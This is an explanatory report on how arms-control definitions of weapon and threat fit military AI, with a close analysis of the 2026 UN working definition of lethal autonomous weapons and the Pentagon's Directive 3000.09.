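# How arms control definitions of weapon and threat could be revised to cover military AI

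## How arms control defines a weapon and a threat

Arms control means limiting, by agreement, which weapons states may possess, how many they may have or how they may use them. Every such agreement depends on a definition. A treaty that bans chemical weapons must specify whether a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is one, and a government that wants to require licences for exporting sensitive drones must specify which drones are sensitive. For most of the twentieth century, these definitions covered objects that an inspector could photograph, weigh or count. They fit military artificial intelligence badly because the part that matters is often a program, which may steer a drone over its last kilometre or only rank buildings for an officer who then orders the strike.

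### Possession, spread and conduct

Three bodies of rules apply to weapons. Arms control limits their possession, numbers or use. Non-proliferation rules are meant to stop weapons, or the means to make them, from spreading to new holders. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the weapon, so an army that deliberately attacks civilians breaks it whether it uses rifles or missiles.

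Biological weapons have come under all of these at different times. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only their use, so states could still stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the stockpiles themselves. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the Convention's 185 parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. Under Article III they also undertake not to transfer them or help anyone else to make them, which is a non-proliferation duty. The Convention does not expressly ban use, but its parties closed that gap at a later review conference by arguing that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

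Writers do not always distinguish between the terms. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes Jozef Goldblat's guide to arms control agreements, which counts eight kinds of measure as arms control, including bans on weapons tests and transfers. The distinction is still useful for AI because a rule about one of these matters can leave the others unaffected. For example, IHL already restricts how a commander may use a program that recommends targets, but no arms control treaty limits who may own one.

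One IHL rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies before any fighting starts. It requires the Protocol's parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to attack. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that some commentators would include such a system if it forms an integral part of military decision-making, while others would include it only if a state has chosen to extend its reviews that far.

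These texts rarely define "threat" directly. Its meaning is implied by a rule's purpose and by what the rule chooses to define. The preamble of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats the spread of the weapons as itself a danger. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group of 42 states, exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms (quoted in Schoernig and Sauer, 2025, *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a course unit on arms control). A rule's definitions can locate the danger in what a thing can do, what its owner intends, the harm that would follow, or who has it.

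### Four ways of defining what a rule covers

Export control mostly works through control lists, which use descriptions and numerical parameters to define the goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has an entry for firearms and automatic weapons with a calibre of 12.7 mm or less. The entry excludes some of these, such as machine guns made before 1890 and handguns designed for slaughtering livestock.

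The US entry for civil drones, number 9A012, is even more exact. The version that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register (2026) in January covered any drone designed to fly under control beyond its operator's unaided sight if it could stay up for an hour or more. It also covered a drone with an endurance of between 30 minutes and an hour if it was designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots). The entry defined "endurance" for specified air conditions, at sea level and with no wind.

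An exporter can apply an entry like this from a data sheet, without judging anyone's intentions. But the numbers become outdated. The Bureau conceded in the same document that its controls had fallen behind the commercial market, where consumers can now cheaply buy technology that once gave armies an advantage. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, most commercially available drones fell under the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security then rewrote it in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), a rule of 14 August. The rule raised the endurance threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and removed the wind test, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Drones Eased Again*. A drone that flies for 45 minutes is therefore no longer subject to those controls,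 though the drone itself has not changed. The Bureau's stated aim was to concentrate on capabilities that an adversary could use against the United States, so it revised the parameters to fit a changed idea of threat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Article II classes every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes form a closed list: industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A rule that bans a thing for any purpose except those it expressly permits is called a general purpose criterion. *What is a CW*, an explainer from The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, says the treaty took this approach to cover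 chemicals that nobody had yet developed, which no list of substances could do.

Intentions are hard to prove, so Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which an outsider can check. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies the same test to microbes and toxins, banning those "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes.

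Chlorine shows the problems with the alternatives to a purpose test. German forces released about 160 tonnes of it near Ypres on 22 April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU's security studies institute (EUISS), and attackers have used it again in recent times. Industry all over the world also uses it. A treaty that banned chlorine as a substance would outlaw its use in water treatment, while one that banned only the chemicals in the Convention's schedules, the lists annexed to it, would miss chlorine, which OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes is on none of them. Under the purpose test, a cylinder of chlorine is lawful in a factory and becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to gas people with it. The schedules only help inspectors decide where to look. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*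 states that a chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one whether or not it is on the schedules.

A definition can also be based on a weapon's effect. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, for example, includes future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of the weapons it lists. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly uses this method, since it defines a chemical as "toxic" if it can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes. Definitions by effect do not go out of date when engineers invent new weapons. But someone has to estimate the effect, preferably before the weapon is used, and governments with different arsenals have reasons to estimate it differently.

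The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines which countries count as nuclear-weapon states, but not what a nuclear weapon is. Article IX(3), in the text of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise not to transfer the weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them. All other parties promise not to receive or make any, and they accept safeguards, the monitoring system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Whether having a bomb breaches the treaty therefore depends on which country has it. The cut-off is clear because a nuclear explosion is a public event with a date, but it is also rigid. India,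 which first tested a device in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

### Where AI strains the definitions

Software can be copied at almost no cost. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and the plant to make it, and safeguards track that material. In minutes, one army can send another a program that recognises tanks in a video feed, and keep its own copy. This most weakens definitions based on who holds a weapon, because no event like a nuclear explosion marks the day a state acquired the program. It also weakens tests based on quantity. Tonnes of nerve agent point to an intention, but one copy of a program can run on a single drone or on ten thousand. A test based on purpose can still apply to things that multiply, as the Biological Weapons Convention's does to microbes, but copying removes the evidence that made the test usable.

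Control lists can name software. The UK list defines it as programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and its separate definition of "technology" includes algorithms and source code. The difficulty is finding a parameter that separates controlled programs from others, as minutes of endurance do for drones. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added intrusion software, meaning tools for breaking into computers, to their control lists, partly because of its implications for human rights. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that critics warned the wording also covered the penetration-testing tools security researchers use to find flaws so they can be repaired. UN members had already spent years discussing malicious code by 2013, but as of 2020 they still had no agreed definition of a cyber weapon.

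The civilian origin of most AI causes a different problem. Many of the attack drones in Ukraine began as off-the-shelf quadcopters, and Schoernig and Sauer describe military AI in general as civilian technology transferred to military use. Governments adopted the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons because chemicals also have civilian uses, but the criterion would be harder to apply to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention can separate permitted from forbidden purposes clearly because its parties have given up chemical warfare altogether, so every use of poison as a method of war is forbidden. States have not given up AI in war. A list of permitted purposes for military AI would have to include logistics, missile defence and, for most governments, a good deal of targeting. The criterion would then have to distinguish one military use from another, where intentions are much harder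 to judge from outside.

Some of those differences depend only on a setting. Military planners divide an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack and engaging it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that waits for its operator's approval before the last step may have the same airframe, camera and warhead as one that does not, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. A list of objects and parameters would put both in the same entry, and a definition by effect would probably also treat them alike, since their warheads do the same damage. Schoernig and Sauer conclude that autonomy is a function that people sometimes hand to machines, not a category of weapon. They point out that shipboard guns such as the American Phalanx have long shot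 down incoming missiles autonomously, with little objection.

The steps can also be spread across several machines. At the Dubai Airshow in 2019, General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the ship, its data went to airborne surveillance and command systems, and a destroyer was then assigned to fire a missile. Only at that point did a human make a decision. It is hard to say which item in this chain a treaty should call the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts each component of a chemical weapon as a chemical weapon, even when the components are stored separately, but it covers munitions and equipment only if they were specifically designed for that purpose. A similar rule for military AI might not cover the satellite, which has many uses besides photographing ships.

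Schoernig and Sauer would regulate specific uses of military AI and the division of labour between human and machine, rather than hardware. This fits the technology better than any list of objects could, but it shifts the rule from possession to conduct, which is harder to verify. Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that arms control has concentrated on particular weapon systems partly because inspectors can monitor a physical object with high accuracy. Inspectors have no comparably accurate way to monitor conduct inside a command post.

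### Four questions to put to a definition

Any proposal to revise these definitions has to answer the same four questions, and the older treaties supply a standard for the answers.

1. What does the definition cover? The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals, munitions and associated equipment, together or separately. For AI the candidates include the armed machine, the program inside it, the software that proposed the target and the network that joins them.

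2. Where does its threshold lie? It may be a number, such as three hours of endurance. It may be a judgement, such as whether a stock is consistent with medical research, or it may be a date. Numbers are the easiest to apply and usually the first to need revision, which is why the Wassenaar states keep their lists under constant review.

3. Whose possession or use does it address? Treaties bind states, and reach everyone else through them: Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prevent the development or possession of such weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. With AI the private holder matters more than it did for nuclear weapons, because companies have much of the expertise and often own or run the system that an army uses.

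4. How can anyone check compliance? The existing regimes check something physical that stands in for the weapon. Nuclear safeguards account for fissile material. Chemical inspectors work from the schedules and from tonnages, and the Convention's definition of a production facility even makes room for a plant that turns out a listed chemical as an unavoidable by-product, so long as it stays within 3 per cent of total output and the plant is open to declaration and inspection.

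The fourth question is the hardest for software, and the biological treaty is the nearest precedent. In the early 1990s, its parties set up a group of experts who examined 21 possible verification measures over four sessions. The group found that some of these measures, used together, could help distinguish permitted from prohibited work. The Convention still has no inspectorate, but a state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. AI is also difficult to verify because even developers struggle to explain how a trained system reaches its outputs, and the methods for finding out require a level of access that conflicts with military secrecy. Persi Paoli and colleagues call such systems "double black boxes" because one black box sits inside another.

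## The United Nations working definition of lethal autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), the UN's term for an autonomous weapon. The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs, through separate protocols. The Group decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. The description is paragraph 25 of the Group's report on three years of talks. Officially it is only a "working characterization", which leaves the scope of any future treaty open.

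The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of the working definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Subparagraph A deals with targets that humans have chosen, B with uses that kill nobody, and C with later changes to the wording.

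To meet the working definition, a system must itself recognise something as a possible target, choose it and attack it. A missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by a pilot therefore does not qualify, nor does a program that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. Chile stressed that a system could qualify without using AI, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the morning session on 31 August. Pakistan added at the same session that paragraph 25 neither prohibits nor permits anything, since the legal consequences come in later paragraphs.

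### From "integrated" to "operating together"

The opening phrase has to cover weapons whose parts are in different places. In November 2024 the draft referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and components, which could suggest a single built unit. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, changed this to a "functionally integrated combination". Mexico later explained that "functionally" mattered because the parts of a system need not be physically joined. A launcher and the computer that selects its targets could then form one weapon system even if they were kilometres apart. Russia, Brazil and Pakistan also wanted the description to cover such systems.

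Sari read the same words to mean that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so on this reading the station was not part of the weapon.

In the Group, the United States objected to "functionally integrated" and wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, finds and attacks the target. The United Kingdom objected that the phrase had no agreed definition, while the United Arab Emirates defended it as technically more precise. On the afternoon of 31 August the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replaced it with "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said the simpler words conveyed the same meaning and delegations were less likely to interpret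 them differently.

The table follows four parts of the main sentence over its last nine months:

| Version | How the parts are joined | Ability | Lethality | Without intervention by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" | no wording | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select and engage" | no wording | "a human operating the system" |
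| 31 August 2026, afternoon draft | components that "operate together" | "to identify, select and engage" | "with lethal force" | "a human being operating the system" |
| 4 September 2026, adopted | components "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "in a way that results in loss of life" | "a human being operating the system" |

Sari doubts that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated". Engineers normally integrate components on purpose, whereas things can operate together much more loosely. In a networked force, a sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may process the data and another unit may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Sari argues that since paragraph 25 depends on capability, a sensor might count as part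 of a LAWS merely because it could feed information to one. States might then have to put the sensor through the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the Group intended it.

The wording of the definition partly answers this worry. It requires the combination to have the capability, so a satellite on its own is not a LAWS. It is harder to decide what belongs to the combination. In the simulated attack on a ship that General Goldfein presented in 2019, a human made the final decision, so the chain falls outside paragraph 25. If software had made that decision, the satellite that detected the ship would seem to be part of a LAWS, because it would be operating together with the destroyer's missiles.

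Two governments tried to limit this effect during the talks. Australia said for the record that it understood the text was not intended to cover decision-support systems that supply information to a LAWS. India pointed out that most of the components in question have more civilian than military uses, and asked for a paragraph to protect peaceful research.

### Capability instead of purpose

The Chair's draft of 31 August had dropped the word "can". Russia, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Pakistan and the United States all asked him to restore it. Ireland argued that components that "operate together to" attack a target might mean only components designed for that purpose. India liked the new wording because it fell somewhere between "can" and India's preferred wording, "designed to".

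China wanted to go further and cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of an autonomous system built to mark targets or illuminate a battlefield, which might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances. A test of capability would then treat the system as a lethal weapon even though it was not built to kill.

In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot down aircraft but proved very effective against tanks. He said that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one, and that a designer's intentions are not always clear. Switzerland had warned that morning that the phrase "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for.

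On 4 September, before the Group adopted the report, the Chair read out the understandings on which it had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of attack, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." The Group had considered wording based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

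Paragraph 25 therefore takes the opposite approach to the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention. This makes sense because machines that can find, choose and kill a target have far fewer civilian uses than chlorine. A purpose test would also be easy to evade, since a state could describe an armed drone as a surveillance aircraft that carries a warhead for emergencies.

A capability test can be hard to apply when software changes what a weapon can do. A drone with a setting that removes the operator's approval can already do everything paragraph 25 describes, so it probably qualifies even when the setting is off. If the drone would first need a software update, it is much less clear whether it qualifies. The Chair's statement did not address this question, which may determine whether the description applies to many drones.

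The test is also broad. Czechia asked the Group not to cover air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming missiles, both of which have only seconds to react. Shipboard guns such as the Phalanx would probably qualify, since they choose their own targets and could kill the crew of an aircraft. Several governments considered this breadth acceptable because the definition does not ban the weapons it covers. France pointed out that IHL still governs any weapon the definition leaves out.

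### The dispute over "lethal"

The Group's mandate covers "lethal" systems, but IHL does not define lethality. Its rules also protect civilians from injury and their property from damage. Panama asked whether an autonomous weapon would still count as lethal if it attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived.

As a compromise, the December 2025 draft kept "lethal" in the name but left it out of the rest of the main sentence. Under subparagraph B, a LAWS still fits the description even if someone can use it without killing, for example to destroy an object or injure a person.

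This did not satisfy Russia, which argued that unless the main sentence referred to death, the text would exceed the mandate by also covering attacks that damaged only infrastructure. Russia proposed "causing death to a person". The United States, India and South Korea also wanted the main sentence to mention lethality. In den Bosch offered them "with lethal force" and told Panama bluntly that he needed the words to get consensus.

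Panama, Cuba, Austria and Brazil were among those who objected that the term does not exist in IHL and appeared to contradict subparagraph B. Brazil suggested "physical force", which would exclude systems without physical effects and avoid an argument about death. Switzerland preferred "force" alone, which the United States was willing to consider. South Korea saw no contradiction in the Chair's wording because the main sentence would describe what a system could do, while subparagraph B would deal with what happened on a particular occasion.

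Pakistan said any such phrase would work only if it described the force a system could apply, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a system was a LAWS until it had fired. The Chair had made the same objection to wording about results.

The phrase the Group adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", still describes a result, and it is closer to Russia's proposal than to the Chair's. Taken alone, it creates the problem Pakistan described. The Chair's reading, which he stated for the record, solves this problem by applying "is capable of" to these words as well, so that a system qualifies if it could kill, whatever happens in a given attack. An autonomous gun firing at empty trucks therefore still counts as a LAWS, but a radio jammer does not. Most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people inside it, so the phrase probably excludes few weapons. That conclusion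 depends on future negotiators accepting the Chair's reading.

### When a human has already chosen the target

In December 2025, subparagraph A was a single sentence providing that a system still counted as a LAWS if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. By the summer of 2026, it also contained an exclusion, which Türkiye described as "dear to our heart". Under this exclusion, a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, it will engage.

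If an army programs a drone with the shape and heat signature of a tank and releases it over a district, the drone is clearly a LAWS, because people have described only the kind of thing it should attack. If an officer sees one tank on a video feed and sends a missile after it, the missile is clearly not a LAWS. The disagreement was about how to classify weapons sent after a group of targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, warned that a "group of targets" could mean "tanks in general". An army could then choose the category, let the weapon select the individual tanks and claim that the exclusion applied. Switzerland gave the example of a weapon sent against all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan observed that in practice armies define groups by their characteristics, so the exclusion could cancel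 the rule that describing targets is not enough.

The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets", which would require a human to have determined each target. In den Bosch rejected this word order because a group of specific targets is just several specific targets, so the word "group" would add nothing. But his United Nations statement of 4 September gave the critics much of what they wanted by recording that a "specific group of targets" is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still a LAWS.

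Under the working definition, a weapon may apparently still choose among the tanks in a formation that a human has identified. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar category, and both the definition and the directive are hard to apply when a formation scatters after launch.

The main sentence concerns what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on how people use the system in a particular attack. The same munition can be a LAWS when its crew gives it a target profile but not when they give it a particular vehicle to attack. A commander can apply that distinction, but an inspector in a warehouse could not, so the description would be hard to use in a treaty that limited how many autonomous weapons a state may own.

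Brazil raised a different problem, the time a weapon may spend searching for its target. The exclusion was meant for "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves to a chosen target soon after launch. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it strikes, may search for hours or even days. By then the circumstances may have changed. For example, a vehicle that was alone on a road may now be parked beside a clinic. In Brazil's view, such a weapon raises the same difficulties as an autonomous one. Ireland said that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

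Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The Chair's afternoon draft used "the moment of engagement". Türkiye objected that this turned one condition into two. Any weapon that chose when to fire at a target its crew had chosen would then count as a LAWS. Singapore noted that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and the United Kingdom said the same of mines and precision-guided munitions.

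Pakistan, on the other hand, called the added words the most important improvement in the text. Bangladesh thought they might be too weak, because a commander could satisfy them by authorising attacks within a long period. By the end of the day the Chair was considering two replacements, the British "circumstances of engagement" and the American "timing of the attack". He did not mention timing when he recorded the Group's understandings on 4 September.

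Singapore and India also argued that the report dealt with duration elsewhere, among the measures for using LAWS. But those measures apply only to systems that paragraph 25 covers, so an excluded munition is subject to the general rules of IHL but not to the special limits on duration. Brazil and Ireland therefore have the better argument, although "moment" was a poor word for their point.

Subparagraph C allows states to revisit all of this. The December draft already let them change the description and exclude certain types of system, and by August the text also let them include more. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight description before treaty negotiations had begun. Pakistan agreed, but warned that narrowing the text now for the sake of precision could permanently exclude the most worrying systems.

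### What the report attaches to the definition

The rest of the report explains what the description means in practice. A week later, In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements affirm that IHL applies, call for control and human judgment over LAWS, and set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Supporters call this a two-tier approach because it prohibits some systems and regulates others.

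The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. For other LAWS, it asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may carry out on its own. People had to be able to deactivate the system in time, and the system was not to significantly change its mission without human intervention. Much of this applies existing IHL to a new kind of weapon.

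The main element of arms control and non-proliferation in that draft was a paragraph that went beyond conduct in war. Under it, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that they could not use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures.

On 3 September 2026 the Chair removed the paragraph on these matters. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers of autonomous military technology or the risk of its diversion to others.

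The report no longer contains the paragraph on who may make, hold or sell lethal autonomous weapons. That deletion largely settles whose possession or use the report addresses, because the remaining text is about how states should develop and use these weapons. It covers private companies only through the states that buy from or regulate them.

Each state would also oversee its own compliance. The December draft relied on states' own legal reviews, testing, training and investigations, and states could voluntarily share how they conduct the legal reviews. It provided for no declarations or inspections, and the Chair described none when he presented the final report. Even with such measures, outsiders would find it hard to check compliance with paragraph 25. They would need to know what the software can do and what the crew decided before a particular attack, and armies have strong reasons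 to keep both secret.

Türkiye limited the report's effect further in a statement on 4 September. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and it reads "must" in the text as referring only to each state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the passage on legal reviews binds it to the Protocol's rule. It also rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control, or the sharing of source code or training data. Türkiye opposes using the Group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

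The report also contains no specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the draft's ban on uncontrollable effects partly meets this request. The second is those designed or used to apply force against people. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, repeats the call for the second ban.

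Sri Lanka and the Holy See supported a ban of this kind in the August talks. Sri Lanka spoke of "digital dehumanization", the reduction of a person to data that a machine matches against a profile. The Holy See argued that moral judgment involves conscience and responsibility and cannot be reduced to calculation. Both arguments would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Such a ban would need its own definition, because paragraph 25 does not distinguish systems that target tanks from systems that target soldiers. China's rejected wording, systems designed primarily to kill people, is close to what the ICRC wants to prohibit. But China proposed it as the outer limit of the whole discussion. It also would not cover an anti-tank weapon that an army used against infantry, whereas the ICRC's phrase "designed or used" would.

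### Whether new law is needed

Russia supported the September report but rejects new rules. At the preparatory meeting, it said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and it wanted each state to decide how humans should control them. The United States favours voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service Jurist. In March 2026, ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reported that both countries opposed binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient.

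This case is partly right, because the commander who launches an autonomous weapon is human and must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Nobody in the Group disputed that, and its drafts affirm that IHL governs future weapons as well as past ones.

But León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that these rules work by directing human decisions. He writes that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings, so the law has to reach beyond individual human intent. If a commander launches a weapon in good faith and it kills civilians for reasons nobody can reconstruct, criminal law may find no person who intended or at least accepted the result. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch described the same concern as a possible accountability gap, since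 IHL places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

Austria made a more modest argument for legal clarity at the preparatory meeting, saying that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Türkiye's statement gives this some support. If the same "must" requires a legal review from one country but not from another, an army cannot work out what it has to do from the claim that existing law suffices.

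A treaty would close the gap only for states that joined it. Ukraine, which is fighting with these weapons, told the Group that how well any instrument worked would depend on states' readiness to accept it. The argument for clearer common rules is stronger than the argument that no law covers autonomous weapons today, but clearer rules would achieve less if the main producers did not join.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

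The experts' report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. It did not specify whether the next stage should be treaty negotiations.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due by the end of that period. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

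Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they don't all count the same thing. The UN transcript of 31 August lists 39 CCW parties, including Austria and Pakistan, that joined Brazil's statement calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Algeria expressed a similar view for the African parties. Also in August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them CCW parties.

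During the Review Conference, the campaign raised its own count of supporting states to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, put the number of states behind binding rules on a short timetable at around 100. Jurist also quotes the ICRC's statement regretting the conference's outcome, but the quoted passage gives no count of states.

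The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and because the conference decides by consensus, a majority could not override them. The parties instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

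Under the new mandate, the Group will draft the provisions first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist.

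## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The UN Group has until 2028 to draft its instrument, but the US military has had a working definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09. The version analysed here, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It is an internal order, so it binds only the Pentagon and its forces, and a president can have it rewritten without consulting other states. Its definitions determine which weapons need the approval of three senior officials before anyone may develop or field them.

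The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, so it avoids the UN's dispute over the word "lethal". It does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

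An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target.

What separates semi-autonomous weapons from the rest is therefore who selects the target:

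| Class | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Required, except for certain defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some electronic attacks |

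The definitions overlap because an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one whose users intend to select targets themselves. Some drones fit both descriptions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack.

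Where categories overlap, the directive classifies a weapon by its intended use. A weapon needs no senior review if the Pentagon intends to use it only semi-autonomously, whatever its software could do. Under paragraph 25, which is based on capability, the same weapon could count as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

### What triggers senior review

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check the legal analysis, the test results, the training of operators and whether the weapon can keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The deputy defense secretary can waive the process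 in cases of urgent military need.

The directive deals with software updates more clearly than paragraph 25 does. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it substantially outside the original approval. A piloted drone also needs one if an update makes it autonomous, unless an exemption covers the new use. Commanders in the field may not make such a change on their own authority.

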